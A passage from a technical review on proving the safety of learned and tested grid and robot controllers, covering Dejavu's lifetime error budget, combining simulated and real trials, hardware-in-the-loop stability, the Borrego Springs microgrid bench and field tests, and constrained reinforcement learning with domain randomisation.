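A company may repeat this for every update, and the chances of error add up. If each test had a 7.5% chance of passing an unsafe controller, the combined bound would exceed 100% after 14 tests. Dejavu sets a total error budget α for the system's lifetime and divides it into shares of 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on, which never add up to more than α. Each share covers the period between one deployment and the next. Within a period, several candidates may be tested on the same records, at error levels set before recording starts. When a candidate passes, it becomes the current controller, recording starts over, and the error level of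 the test it passed can be reused in the next period. This is valid because a safe candidate cannot have caused a false pass, and if the candidate was unsafe, the lifetime guarantee has already failed.

### Dejavu's three benchmarks

None of the three benchmarks involved physical hardware. The "production" environment was a second simulator, with settings that made the training simulator too optimistic.

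| Benchmark | A step costs 1 if | Cost limit | How "production" differed | Production steps used, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetahVelocity, a running robot | Speed exceeds 3.21 m/s | 5 | Motors 10–30% stronger, up to 10% less mass, up to 20% less damping | 9.57 million |
| PointGoal, a robot moving to a target | The robot enters a hazard area | 8 | Motors 10–30% stronger, 10–35% less damping, commands one step late | 8.65 million |
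| IcyLake, a 4 × 4 grid | The agent is on an icy tile | 1.4 | Moves succeed 30–40% of the time instead of 50% | 0.80 million |

Tangri and Calliess ran each of three benchmarks 20 times, allowing at most a 10% chance that any controller ever deployed would exceed the limit. Dejavu met that target on all three. It also earned more reward than the other two methods that stayed safe. One was an older off-policy test, which hardly improved on the starting controller, and the other was SPiDR, which trains under varied simulated physics. A method that learned directly in production earned the most reward but often deployed controllers that exceeded the limit.

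Twenty runs are too few to confirm the 10% figure by themselves. Even if none of the 20 runs produced an unsafe deployment, the 95% upper bound on a benchmark's rate of unsafe deployments would be about 14%. The amount of data is also large for a physical system. If the village controller acted every five seconds, 9.57 million steps would take about a year and a half.

The IcyLake result also doesn't follow from the decision rule as stated. With a discount factor of 0.99 and recordings of 100 steps, the allowance r for costs after the recording ends is 36.6, so no candidate could meet a limit of 1.4. The result makes sense only if costs stop when the 100-step episode ends, which may be true in a game but not on a power grid.

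### Does simulator quality affect only the amount of data?

Tangri and Calliess claim that the simulator's quality affects how much production data a test needs, but not the safety guarantee. This is correct under their assumptions, because the simulator only generates candidates and the bound is calculated entirely from production records. If a bad simulator generates bad candidates, the test rejects them.

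The amount of data needed can be impractical, though. Their lower bound on the average number of runs grows in inverse proportion to the slack, which is the distance between the candidate's expected cost and the limit. On HalfCheetahVelocity, a candidate with an expected cost of 4 against the limit of 5 would need at least about 2,100 runs in the first test, twice the 1,024 that the experiment allowed. A simulator that produces only such candidates may never lead to an update.

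The claim also depends on the weights staying below the cap, and in the experiments some exceeded it. Without capping, the weights average exactly 1. After capping, they averaged 0.80, 0.92 and 0.98 on the three benchmarks, so the estimates left out some of the candidates' cost. If the lost weight were spread evenly across steps, the estimate for HalfCheetahVelocity could be too low by as much as 20, four times the cost limit. The real error was probably much smaller, since that figure assumes the maximum cost at every step. But the theorem doesn't strictly cover these runs, and the evidence that the deployed controllers were safe comes from separate test episodes.

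Simulator quality can affect safety through this gap. Training keeps each candidate close to the current controller, but measures closeness only in states that the simulator visits. In states that occur only in production, the two controllers may differ widely. The weights can then exceed the cap, and the test can underestimate the cost in the states the simulator missed.

The guarantee also assumes a safe starting controller. For two benchmarks, Tangri and Calliess trained that controller in simulation under a much stricter cost limit and selected it by evaluating it under the worst production settings. They then confirmed it was safe by running it in production. The safety of the first deployment therefore still depends on the simulator or on knowledge of the real system.

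Engineers also cannot use the current controller's records, or the results of earlier tests on those records, to train or choose a candidate. Otherwise they could keep adjusting candidates until one fitted chance patterns in the data. For example, if engineers update a digital twin with this month's field data and train a candidate in the twin, they cannot test the candidate on the same data.

Tangri and Calliess acknowledge that Dejavu assumes independent runs in an unchanging environment. A grid never resets between runs, and successive hours of one afternoon are not independent. New panels, appliances and lines also change the conditions the records describe.

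The guarantee covers expected discounted cost, which can be low even when rare but severe violations occur. Engineers could instead score each run 1 if any violation occurs and 0 otherwise, without discounting, and limit the expected score to 0.001. With weights capped at 2.7, passing at 95% confidence would take about 16,000 runs of the old controller without a violation. The cap means that no sequence of events is more than 2.7 times as likely under the new controller as under the old one, so the old controller's record has to be better than the limit by that factor.

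### Combining many simulated runs with a few real ones

Counting simulated runs alongside real ones can give a misleading safety estimate. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) gives a made-up example with 17 near misses in 500 road scenarios (3.4%) and 45 in 2,000 comparable simulated ones (2.25%). Pooling them would make the car look safer than it is. The engineers in the example improve the simulator until it gives 58 near misses in 2,000 (2.9%), and then accept it. If they tuned it to match those same 500 road scenarios, however, the agreement would be weaker evidence of the simulator's accuracy than it appears.

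Prediction-powered inference corrects the bias instead of trying to remove it. Engineers run n scenarios both in reality and in simulation, and another N in simulation only. The estimate is

average of the N simulated results + average of (real − simulated) over the n pairs

If the simulator gives a failure rate of 1%, and the real rate in paired real and simulated runs is two percentage points higher than the simulated rate, the estimate is 3%. This estimate is right on average, however bad the simulator is, provided all the scenarios come from the same distribution. But its precision depends on how much the difference between real and simulated results varies from pair to pair.

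Suppose half of all trials fail, both in reality and in simulation. The variance of a single real result is then 0.25. If the simulator gives the right result in 90% of trials, the difference between the real and simulated results is 0 in those trials and +1 or −1 in the rest. The variance of that difference is 0.10, so 100 pairs of real and simulated trials are worth 250 real trials alone. If the simulator is right only half the time, the variance of the difference is 0.50, and 100 pairs are worth only 50 real trials because subtracting an unrelated simulated result adds noise.

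Control variates fix this by multiplying the simulated results by a factor that shrinks towards zero as their correlation with real results, ρ, weakens. With the best factor and unlimited simulation, n pairs of real and simulated trials give as precise an estimate as n/(1 − ρ²) real trials alone. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) describes ρ² as the share of the variation in real results that the predictions (here, the simulated results) explain.

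| Simulated and real results agree in | Correlation | 100 pairs are worth, plain correction | 100 pairs are worth, best factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% of trials | 0.9 | 500 real trials | 526 |
| 90% | 0.8 | 250 | 278 |
| 75% | 0.5 | 100 | 133 |
| 60% | 0.2 | 63 | 104 |
| 50% | 0 | 50 | 100 |

The last column is slightly optimistic because engineers have to estimate the best factor from the same few pairs. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, calculated when the errors in that estimate outweigh the benefit. For normally distributed data, using the simulator helps only if the correlation exceeds 1/√(n − 2), which is 0.24 for 20 pairs and 0.13 for 60.

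### How many real trials the robot studies saved

Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, tested a robot arm that picks up toy kitchen items and similar objects. They used 60 objects tested both in reality and in simulation, and 700 more tested only in simulation. The correlation between real and simulated results was 0.72, and the method reduced the number of real trials needed by just over 25%. The formula above gives a reduction of nearly half, but it assumes the best factor and leaves out the extra trials needed for a confidence interval that is valid for small samples.

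They also tested a general-purpose robot controller with objects placed at four starting positions. The correlation was 0.59 and the saving just over 20%. When they left out the one difficult position, the correlation fell to about −0.05 and the saving disappeared. The simulator evidently distinguished the hard position from the easy ones but could not predict which objects the arm would drop at the easy ones. A grid simulator could similarly predict violations well over a whole year, because it distinguishes sunny days from cloudy ones, yet be useless for predicting which sunny days are dangerous.

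The largest reduction in real-world data comes from a driving study. In *Sim2Val*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025) estimated how close a self-driving car comes to other vehicles at intersections. They used 138 real events, each paired with a simulated version, and 781 additional simulated events. Their estimate was as precise as one from 807 real events. The correlation between the paired real and simulated results was 0.995. But their simulator reconstructs recorded drives, and the same driving software produced both sides of each pair, so much of the traffic was the same by design. New software that drives differently could lower the correlation.

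For a four-legged robot's ability to follow speed commands, Luo and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between simulated and real results, and using 200 pairs of these results did not reduce the number of real trials needed. They then used 50 of the pairs to train a model that predicts the real result from the simulated one and the command. This raised the correlation to 0.62, enough for 145 pairs to replace 200. Counting the 50 training pairs brings the total to 195, so the method saves only five pairs unless the training data come from somewhere else.

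*Beyond Binary Success* (2026), which introduced the MetaFine robot benchmark, measured accuracy rather than trials saved. For each of two controllers, it combined 1,000 simulated runs with three separate sets of 20 pairs and compared the estimates with 300 real runs. For one controller, the real trials in each set gave success rates of 75%, 55% and 75% on their own, the combined estimates were 70%, 66% and 71%, and the 300 real runs gave 65%. The combined estimates varied much less, but all three were too high. They used the same 1,000 simulated runs, so their agreement makes the error look smaller than it is.

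Engineers can sometimes save more real trials by measuring each one in more detail. A different paper with the same main title, *Beyond Binary Success* (2026), reports that a test that scores partial progress and can stop early needs up to 70% fewer trials to compare two robot controllers. The survey *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) cites a case where it takes 80 pass-or-fail trials to establish a difference between controllers, but only 18 with a continuous score. On a grid, the margin is such a score, so recording that a day peaked at 1.049 per unit is more informative than recording a "pass".

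### Rare failures

These methods estimate averages, and the robots in the studies failed often. Luo and colleagues point out that rare, severe outcomes need separate treatment. If the real failure rate is one in a thousand, 60 pairs will probably contain no real failure. If the paired simulations contain none either, every difference is zero and the combined estimate equals the simulator's rate. But the zero-failure rule still applies to the pairs. If the simulator missed no real failures in 60 pairs, the rate of missed failures could still be 5%. Getting that bound below one in a thousand takes about 3,000 pairs, which is as many real trials as engineers would need without a simulator.

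More efficient sampling can find rare failures only if the model includes them. Even then, existing techniques still take many model runs, as Xu and Spence (2025) note in *Adaptive Machine Learning-Driven Multi-Fidelity Stratified Sampling for Failure Analysis*.

Engineers need fewer real trials if they concentrate them on dangerous conditions. Suppose grid records show that a short circuit occurs near the village on one day in a thousand. If the controller handles 300 realistic short circuits without a violation, its failure rate per short circuit is below about 1%, so short circuits cause violations on fewer than one day in 100,000. Demonstrating the same rate for ordinary days would take 300,000 days of testing without a violation, so engineers would need another argument for those days, such as a bound on how far the real voltage can drift from the simulated one. They also can't stage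 300 short circuits on a live line, so they have to test real controllers and inverters against a simulated grid.

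## Co-simulation and hardware-in-the-loop studies of grid controllers

Engineers can test a real controller or inverter against a simulated grid without short-circuiting a live line. But the parts of the test setup exchange values only at intervals, while the parts of a real grid influence each other continuously. Even if each part is accurate on its own, connecting them this way can make a stable system look unstable, or an unstable one look stable.

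### Errors from exchanging values

Suppose one program simulates the frequency of a small grid that has separated from the main network, and another simulates the grid's generator. Surplus power raises the frequency, and the generator cuts its output when the frequency is high, so the two swing up and down. With f and p as the deviations of frequency and power from their normal values, in suitably scaled units,

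df/dt = p − 0.1f

dp/dt = −f − 0.1p

The swing repeats every 6.3 seconds and shrinks by about 10% per second. If both equations had +0.1 instead of −0.1, the swing would grow by about 11% per second and the grid would be unstable.

The two programs exchange f and p at fixed intervals. In the simplest method, each program holds the last value it received until the next exchange. In another, the programs repeat each interval until their values at the end of it match, then use those values for the whole interval. In both methods, each program solves its own equation exactly, so any error comes from the exchange.

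| Real swing, per second | Exchange every | Holding old values | Agreeing on end values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shrinks by 10% | 0.1 s | Shrinks by 5% | Shrinks by 14% |
| Shrinks by 10% | 0.5 s | Grows by 14% | Shrinks by 27% |
| Grows by 11% | 0.1 s | Grows by 16% | Grows by 5% |
| Grows by 11% | 0.5 s | Grows by 37% | Shrinks by 12% |

When the simulators exchange data every 0.1 seconds, both methods correctly show whether the grid is stable. At half a second, which is still about 13 exchanges per swing, holding old values makes the stable grid look unstable. Agreeing on end values makes the unstable grid look stable, which is the more dangerous error. Engineers can check for both errors by shortening the interval until the result stops changing. Halving it once may not be enough, because at a quarter of a second, agreeing on end values still makes the unstable grid's swings appear to shrink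 by about 2% per second.

An event can also fall entirely between two exchanges. Suppose an inverter disconnects if the voltage stays above 1.20 per unit for 0.16 seconds. If the grid simulator sends the voltage only once a second, it can miss a 0.2-second spike, and the simulated inverter stays connected when the real one would have disconnected. Salcedo, Nowocin and colleagues (2016), in *Development of a Real-Time Hardware-in-the-Loop Power Systems Simulation Platform*, chose a time step of 80 microseconds for this reason. This gives about four points per cycle at around 3 kilohertz, the frequency of the fastest transients that a fault usually causes on a distribution grid.

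Co-simulation can also hide the time a controller needs to calculate. In the one-day voltage-control test by Otte and colleagues, the optimisation paused for about 30 seconds after every 15 steps, and a coordinating program kept these pauses from disturbing the exchange of signals. On a real feeder, the voltage would keep changing while the controller calculated.

Some quantities depend on each other with no delay. The current an appliance draws depends on the voltage at its socket, and that voltage depends on the current through the line. A single program can solve the two equations together. If the equations are split between two programs, each needs the other's result first. The programs can start from a guess and repeat the exchange until their results agree, but a power HIL bench cannot do this because it has no way to return a real inverter to an earlier state.

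### The stability condition for power HIL

The simplest power HIL test has a simulated source with voltage Vs and impedance Zs, which feeds a real device with impedance Zh. (Impedance is the ratio of voltage to current, the alternating-current version of resistance.) In the real circuit, the voltage at the device would settle at

v* = Vs · Zh/(Zs + Zh)

On the bench, an amplifier applies the voltage v(k) at step k, and the device draws a current v(k)/Zh. The simulator receives that current one step late and subtracts the voltage drop it would cause across Zs:

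v(k+1) = Vs − (Zs/Zh) · v(k)

Subtracting v* from both sides shows what happens to an error:

v(k+1) − v* = −(Zs/Zh) · (v(k) − v*)

Each step multiplies the error by Zs/Zh and reverses its sign, so the voltage settles only if Zs/Zh is below 1.

If Vs = 1 and Zs/Zh = 2, the correct voltage is 0.333. If the bench starts at 0.30, the next values are 0.40, 0.20, 0.60, −0.20 and 1.40. With a step of 95 microseconds, an initial error of 0.001 would grow past 1 in under a millisecond. In practice, the amplifier would reach its limits or a protective device would stop the test. The real circuit could be two resistors in series, which cannot oscillate, so the instability comes entirely from the bench.

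With Zs/Zh = 0.5, the correct voltage is 0.667. From the same starting value, the bench gives 0.85, 0.575, 0.713, 0.644 and 0.678, and soon settles at 0.667.

Real impedances change with frequency. The test is stable if the ratio Zs/Zh stays below 1 at every frequency, although some tests that exceed this limit are stable too. A long, weak line has a large Zs and a powerful inverter has a small Zh, so tests of large inverters on weak grids are the hardest to keep stable. Real inverters are also more likely to become unstable under these conditions.

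Engineers can reverse the direction of the exchange. If the simulator sends a current and the hardware returns a voltage, the same derivation gives

i(k+1) = Vs/Zs − (Zh/Zs) · i(k)

The test is now stable when Zh/Zs is below 1, which includes the case that diverged before. It requires an amplifier that controls current, which few laboratories have.

A more common remedy is a filter that smooths the exchanged signal. Suppose the amplifier moves only a quarter of the way towards each newly calculated voltage:

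v(k+1) = 0.75 · v(k) + 0.25 · (Vs − (Zs/Zh) · v(k))

For Zs/Zh = 2, each step now multiplies the error by 0.25 instead of −2. The voltage settles quickly, and at the right value.

However, the filter also weakens real fast fluctuations. At 95 microseconds per step, a fluctuation that repeats every eight steps has a frequency of about 1.3 kilohertz, which is within the 1 to 2 kilohertz range in which an inverter's controls respond, according to Salcedo and colleagues. The filter reduces such a fluctuation to about 35% of its size. If the inverter and the real line would together return it at twice its size, it would grow on the real line, but on the bench it comes back at 70% and dies out. The inverter then passes the test despite being unstable on the real line. A stronger filter makes the bench more stable but hides more of this instability. Engineers can vary the filter to see whether the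 inverter's stability margin changes, but the bench itself becomes unstable if they weaken the filter too far.

### Microgrid controllers on the bench

A controller HIL bench has no power interface, and its main attraction is that a bad command can damage only a simulated model of the power equipment. Salcedo and colleagues describe a utility that did most of its testing of a small battery microgrid on the final equipment. After a year, the utility discovered that its tests of rapid changes in the battery's output had damaged a 750 kVA transformer.

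Salcedo and colleagues say the main challenge is developing validated models of the power equipment, and they left validation of their own models to later work. For a demonstration in October 2015, they connected microgrid controllers from two companies and commercial controllers for two diesel generators to their MIT Lincoln Laboratory test bench. They simulated the engines, battery, solar panels and grid, and wrote their own control software for the battery, panels and breakers. The demonstration included no faults, and all separations from the main grid were planned.

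*Lessons Learned From Hardware-in-the-Loop Testing of Microgrid Control Systems* (Limpaecher, Salcedo and colleagues, 2017) describes the laboratory's next, more demanding campaign. The tests used a simulated microgrid called Banshee, based on a small industrial facility with a demand of 5 to 14 megawatts. Four manufacturers connected their commercial microgrid controllers to it. Three protective relays, two generator controllers and two inverter controllers were also real hardware.

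In the standard test, the main grid fails after two minutes. One of the three feeders then blacks out unless its diesel generator is already running and the microgrid controller disconnects enough load before the generator trips. A minute later, the controller may restart the microgrid from its own sources. Further steps test reconnection to the main grid and the response to faults at several points.

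In one recorded run, a relay sent a trip signal about 200 milliseconds after a simulated fault. The breaker opened about 100 milliseconds later, the generator briefly exceeded its capacity, and the controller shed load until the frequency recovered. The relay was real, so its measured delay includes the effects of its firmware and protection logic. The breaker's delay and the changes in frequency were simulated. If the real engine slowed down faster than the simulated one, the same controller could shed load too late.

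Limpaecher and colleagues checked those models against data from several similar grids in service. They required the simulated response to reasonably match the measured response to a similar disturbance, but they give no figures for the remaining error. This check can catch a model that behaves unlike any real generator, but a model that passes may still differ from the particular generator a customer will install.

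Configuring and testing the communication between controllers took a lot of time during the campaign. Limpaecher and colleagues recommend connecting at least one real example of every device until the modelling team knows it well. They also recommend testing the limits within which a generator may reconnect to the grid, especially when the two voltages are far out of step, because reconnecting at the wrong moment can damage equipment.

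A larger test bench does not necessarily give stronger evidence. In *Demonstration of 17 Industry-Grade Controllers and Relays* (2026), Patekar, Kabalan and colleagues connected seven generator controllers, four inverter controllers and six relays to five simulators running in parallel. All the engines, inverters and lines were simulated. While the microgrid ran on its own, they raised the load from 200 to 400 kilowatts in steps of 50, then lowered it again, and found no oscillations.

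This shows that the 11 controllers can run together on the bench, but the load steps were mild and the paper reports no tests with faults. Patekar and colleagues also gave every line the same impedance. In a real microgrid, line impedances differ, so voltages vary between sources and the sources tend to share reactive power unevenly. The team mentions fine-tuning parameters to keep the controllers from tripping, which partly explains the smooth result.

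The paper reports that the four battery inverters took 70% of any extra load and the seven generators took 30%, but the stated settings should give about 59% and 41%. The controllers used droop, a rule under which each source lets the frequency fall slightly as its output rises, so that all sources share a change in load. With the paper's 4% droop, a fall of 0.1 hertz makes each inverter add 5.2 kilowatts and each generator 2.1. Some controllers may have had other settings, but a test meant to confirm load sharing should have revealed the difference.

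*Hardware-in-the-Loop Test Bed and Test Methodology for Microgrid Controller Evaluation* (Prabakar, Pratt and colleagues, 2018) describes one of two National Renewable Energy Laboratory (NREL) projects that involved planned sites. The project combined a real microgrid controller and a real battery inverter with a simulation of a proposed campus microgrid. The tests covered normal operation, planned and unplanned separation from the main grid, running alone, and reconnection.

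*Controller-Hardware-in-the-Loop Evaluation of a Microgrid Controller for a Microgrid System* (Xie, Singh and colleagues, 2024) tested a Siemens controller for the Bronzeville microgrid. The controller and its communication protocol were real, but the grid was a simulated future version of Bronzeville with several grid-forming inverters, which set voltage and frequency themselves instead of following the grid's. In the tests, the controller ran the microgrid disconnected from the main grid for up to 24 hours, restarted it after a blackout and resynchronized it with the main grid.

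None of these five simulated microgrids had an exact physical counterpart at the time of the tests. Two were generic, one was an adapted feeder, and two represented future systems. The tests could expose faulty firmware, slow responses and misread messages, but no one could measure the error in the simulated part because there was no matching site to compare it with.

### Borrego Springs on the bench and on site

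San Diego Gas & Electric has run a microgrid since 2013 in Borrego Springs, a California desert community at the end of a long transmission line. Diesel generators originally set its voltage and frequency. *Development of an integrated platform for hardware-in-the-loop evaluation of microgrids* (Wang, Pratt and colleagues, 2021) describes how NREL tested the microgrid on a bench before commissioning. The utility had expected the next step, fully renewable operation, to be easy. After the tests, its engineer Thomas Bialek told NREL that "there are still a lot of things we don't understand or appreciate".

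The utility then gave the leading role to a 1-megawatt battery with a grid-forming inverter, supported by a smaller battery and an ultracapacitor, which delivers short bursts of power. Two accounts allow a comparison of the new system on the bench and on site. *Power-Hardware-in-the-Loop Experiments of a Microgrid With a Grid-Forming Battery Inverter* (Pratt, Prabakar and Symko-Davies, 2025) reports bench tests, and *Grid Resiliency with a 100% Renewable Microgrid* (Abcede, McGrath and colleagues, 2025) covers the whole project, including two rounds of field tests.

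The bench used the same microgrid controller as the site. The bench's 88-kilowatt inverter came from the same product line as the site's leading inverter and had the same controls. The team multiplied the smaller inverter's output by 11.36 to represent the full-size one. They simulated the lines, rooftop solar panels, diesel generators, smaller battery and ultracapacitor.

The utility checked the grid model against recordings from 2018 and 2019. Simulated and measured power agreed closely, except for a period when the model could not reproduce the reactive power. However, the 2018 comparison used the recorded load as an input, so good agreement on total power was to be expected. For the 2019 event, the team kept adjusting the generator's control parameters to improve the match in frequency and voltage. Diesel generators led the microgrid in both recordings, so neither could validate the model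 for a grid led by a battery inverter.

#### The bench's own errors

The Borrego bench connected hardware to simulation through a real inductor and a matching simulated one. If the two impedances match, the same voltages produce the same current on both sides. The signals arrived six time steps late, a lag of 12 degrees in a 60-hertz cycle. Before the team compensated for the delay, the hardware produced about 7.2 kilovars of reactive power while the simulated grid received only 3.8. Real power matched even without compensation, so a test that measured only real power would have missed the problem.

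A fixed phase correction of 12 degrees compensates for the delay at 60 hertz, but the same delay shifts the phase by about 120 degrees at 600 hertz. Good agreement at the grid's normal frequency is therefore not evidence of accuracy for faster oscillations.

Pratt and colleagues also measured how accurately the bench transferred real power:

| Power of the real inverter | Share of its rating | Error |
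|---|---|---|
| 7.1 kW | 8% | 33% |
| 14.7 kW | 17% | 9% |
| 22.4 kW | 25% | 2% |
| 30.4 kW | 35% | 1% |
| 38.8 kW | 44% | 1% |
| 47.4 kW | 54% | 3% |

In the separation tests without diesel that Abcede and colleagues list, the leading battery supplied the equivalent of 100 to 200 kilowatts, which corresponds to about 9 to 18 kilowatts on the real inverter. The error in that range was well above its minimum. The measurements also stop at about half the inverter's rating, but large load steps can push the inverter beyond that.

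The simulated ultracapacitor caused a different problem. It was set to supply power once the frequency fell below 59.94 hertz, but in early bench tests it did not respond because a filter in its model smoothed away fast changes in frequency. After the team replaced the frequency signal, the ultracapacitor reached full output in 190 milliseconds instead of 280. This was still too slow to matter much, because the frequency stayed below the 59.94 hertz threshold for only about 75 milliseconds in the tests. With a real ultracapacitor on the bench, the team could have measured the response time instead of changing a model's input until the model responded faster.

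#### Frequency dips on the bench and on site

The field tests used the real batteries on sections of the microgrid without customers. The first round, in November 2023, was held before the ultracapacitor was ready, and the second included it.

| Test | Where | Lowest frequency | Dip below 60 Hz per 100 kW added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned separation | Bench | 59.89 Hz | – |
| Planned separation | Site, 2023 | 59.98 Hz | – |
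| 200 kW added | Bench | 59.58 Hz | 0.21 Hz |
| 400 kW added | Site, 2023 | About 58.6 Hz | 0.35 Hz |
| 600 kW added | Site, second round | 59.77 Hz | 0.04 Hz |
| 1,000 kW added | Site, second round | 59.63 Hz | 0.04 Hz |

For planned separation, the bench and site results differed by 0.09 hertz, and the bench gave the worse result. For added load, the dip per 100 kilowatts on the bench was about 40% smaller than on site in 2023, but more than five times larger than on site in the second round.

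The bench and field tests are not matched pairs, so the differences between them do not measure the bench's error alone. The two field rounds differ by a factor of about nine. The ultracapacitor probably explains only part of that, because it supplied 140 of the 600 kilowatts. Inverter settings can matter as much. Between two rounds of bench tests, the team reduced the leading inverter's droop from 2% to 0.2%, which cuts the lasting fall in frequency for a given load by a factor of ten. The instruments also differed. The 2023 field recorder took a reading every 33 milliseconds, so a 75-millisecond dip would appear in only two or three readings.

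Whether the bench result transferred depends on the safety property. The microgrid kept running through all the load steps above, on the bench and on site. But the project's stated target was stricter and required the frequency to stay within 0.5% of 60 hertz, or between 59.7 and 60.3. The 200-kilowatt step on the bench already violated that target. The 400-kilowatt step on site missed it by more than a hertz, although Abcede and colleagues describe all operations in that round as successful.

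The difference matters because older rooftop solar inverters may disconnect below 59.3 hertz. If customers had been connected in 2023, the dip to 58.6 hertz could have switched off some of their panels and worsened the power shortage. In the second round, restarting the microgrid and adding 500 kilowatts of load took the frequency to 59.196 hertz. The report describes this as within bounds, but it is below the 59.3-hertz threshold. The ultracapacitor did not respond then either.

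Tests with diesel generators give a further reason for caution. On the bench, a simulated generator ran together with the batteries at heavy load, and the frequency stayed stable but oscillated. The team could not tell how much its generator model contributed to the oscillation. On site, the team tried twice to add a 1-megawatt load while a real generator was running, and the generator tripped both times. The set-ups differed too much to tell whether the bench test should have predicted this. The site had also recently replaced its 1.8-megawatt generators with 2.15-megawatt ones, and the bench model still represented the old ones.

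NREL had planned more bench runs based on the second field round, but budget and timing prevented them. Using the site's settings and load steps in those runs would have shown how much of the disagreement came from the simulated grid.

#### The case nobody tested on the full system

A planned separation is fairly gentle, because the controller first reduces the flow to the main grid to less than 50 kilowatts. When a fault cuts the line without warning, the batteries have to make up the whole difference at once. The bench tests with the full Borrego model and the field tests both covered planned separations, restarts and load steps.

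The team studied unplanned separation mainly in an offline simulation. Of three cases, two failed and the third was borderline. The manufacturer could not supply a model of its inverter, so NREL wrote one. Abcede and colleagues caution that findings about the model's controls do not apply directly to the inverters on site.

NREL ran an unplanned separation with real power hardware, but on a very simple simulated grid and with a related fuel-cell inverter. A signal sent directly from the simulated switch triggered that inverter to start setting the voltage and frequency. The Borrego battery inverter has to wait for a command from the microgrid controller, which can take a couple of hundred milliseconds. A bench with the real controller, the real inverter and the full grid model could test whether the microgrid keeps running through that delay.

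The bench tests still improved the deployment by showing that some inverter parameters needed changing before the first field test. The same microgrid controller then restarted and separated the real system successfully. But no suitable outage occurred during the project, so the utility never ran the community on the new system, and there are no measurements yet with customers' appliances and rooftop panels connected.

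### Wind turbines, where bench and field agree closely

Wind-turbine manufacturers have a stronger reason to compare benches with the field, because they need certificates of how their turbines affect the grid. Certification used to depend on field tests, which require waiting for suitable wind. In the German project CertBench, engineers tested a complete nacelle (the housing with the generator and its electronics) on a bench. A simulated rotor drives the nacelle, while an artificial grid produces voltage dips and frequency changes on demand (Fraunhofer IWES, *How accurately can system test benches simulate the conditions of field tests?*). In *CertBench*, Jassmann, Frehn and colleagues (2021) report the first certification of a turbine's electrical properties based only on bench measurements.

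In later ride-through tests of a commercial 3.2-megawatt turbine, bench results differed from field and simulation results by less than 1%. How accurately the bench imitated the grid's impedance was among the factors that mattered most, as expected from the power HIL equations.

This close agreement is not a reason to expect the same accuracy from the Borrego bench. A ride-through test mostly tests the turbine's electrical equipment, which is real on the bench. The voltage dip is a defined input, and the rotor has little time to change speed during a short fault. At Borrego Springs, the frequency after a load step depends on every source and load in the microgrid, and most of them were simulated. A certificate for one turbine also does not show how a hundred of them behave together on a weak line.

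Limpaecher and colleagues also compared simulated responses with field measurements, but of the projects discussed here, only Borrego Springs and the wind-turbine work give figures for the difference. Two projects are too few to estimate a typical error for HIL tests, especially because the Borrego tests were not matched.

Grid planners are nevertheless starting to use benches as a reference for their models. According to ERCOT's *IBRWG Meeting Minutes* (2026), a NERC group is comparing models of individual inverters and plant controllers with controller HIL tests, and is working out numerical ranges that a model's response must fall within. Meeting these ranges can show that a model reproduces the real controller's firmware and delays. But the bench still simulates the power electronics and the grid, so a model could meet the ranges and contain the same errors in how the bench simulates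 them.

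## Controllers that learned their constraints in simulation

A controller trained by reinforcement learning learns its control rule from the simulator, so the simulator's errors can affect the rule itself as well as distort its test results. An engineer who writes the rule by hand can leave a margin for those errors. Whether a learned safety limit holds on real equipment depends partly on how training treats the limit.

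### Why training ends near the limit

In constrained reinforcement learning, the algorithm looks for a control rule π that solves

maximise J(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d

where J is the expected total reward, C is the expected total cost and d is the budget for that cost. For the village, J could be the solar energy that reaches the grid and C the minutes of voltage violation. The simulator supplies both numbers.

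A common method sets a price on each unit of cost and subtracts the charge from the reward. After each round of training, it updates the price, with η as the step size:

price ← max(0, price + η · (C − d))

While the controller's unsafe behavior in simulation exceeds the allowed limit, training raises the penalty for it, and the controller becomes more careful. While unsafe behavior is below the limit, training lowers the penalty, and the controller takes more risk if that increases its reward. Training therefore tends to settle where the amount of unsafe behavior in simulation is close to the limit.

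In the village, more solar output means a higher voltage, so a trained controller might hold the noon voltage at 1.049 per unit, just inside the limit of 1.05. If the real line runs 0.002 higher than the simulated one, the voltage stays at 1.051 while the sun is strong. Three hours of strong sun would then cause 180 minutes of violation, when only 15 are allowed. A more conservative rule with a target of 1.03 would keep the voltage within the limit despite the same error in the model.

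Training can also lead the controller to the situations where the simulator is most misleading. Suppose the simulator overstates the voltage in some situations and understates it in others. The controller learns to avoid the situations where the voltage is overstated, because it is penalized there, and often enters those where the voltage is understated, because it can earn more reward there with no apparent penalty. If an engineer measures the simulation gap in randomly chosen situations, the errors may average out, and the engineer may still underestimate the errors in the situations this controller often enters.

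A higher reward does not show that a controller is safe. *A Reinforcement Learning-based Volt-VAR Control Dataset and Testing Environment* (2022) describes learned controllers on simulated feeders with 13, 123 and 8,500 buses (the points where lines and equipment connect). The controllers soon earned more reward than the feeders' default controls but kept violating the voltage limits, because reducing energy losses conflicted with holding the voltage steady.

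### Training on many versions of the simulator

Domain randomisation is the usual remedy for an inaccurate simulator. Designers train the controller on many versions of the simulator, each with different values for uncertain properties, such as a line's impedance or an inverter's delay. They hope that a controller that works in all the versions will also work on the real system.

The standard method is weak on safety because it averages the safety cost over the simulated versions. A controller with costs of 0, 0 and 15 in three simulated villages averages 5, which meets a budget of 5. If the real village resembles the third one, the cost is three times the budget.

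The method can fail even when every version is nearly right, as As, Qu and colleagues (2025) show in *SPiDR*. In their example, a single decision leads either to a state that brings both reward and cost at every later step, or to a harmless state that brings neither. With an error of one percentage point, the probabilities of reaching the costly state are:

| Action | In every simulator | In reality |
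|---|---|---|
| A | 51% | 52% |
| B | 50% | 51% |

The budget allows 51%. Training selects A because it earns more reward than B and just meets the budget in simulation, but A slightly exceeds the budget in reality, where B would have been safe. A more accurate simulator would reduce the excess but not eliminate it, because the controller uses up the whole budget. Adding more simulators would not help, since they all contain the same error.

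Wider randomisation may not help if the simulator lacks the relevant physics. In a race-car task, the training simulator used a simplified car, and the test simulator added tyre forces and detailed motor dynamics. When the range of throttle settings in training was widened from 0.4–0.6 to 0.1–0.9, the controller still did not meet its constraint in the test.

### A penalty where the versions disagree

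SPiDR is a pessimistic form of domain randomisation. At every training step, several versions of the simulator predict the next state after the same action, and the algorithm replaces the cost c with

c̃(s, a) = c(s, a) + λ · v(s, a)

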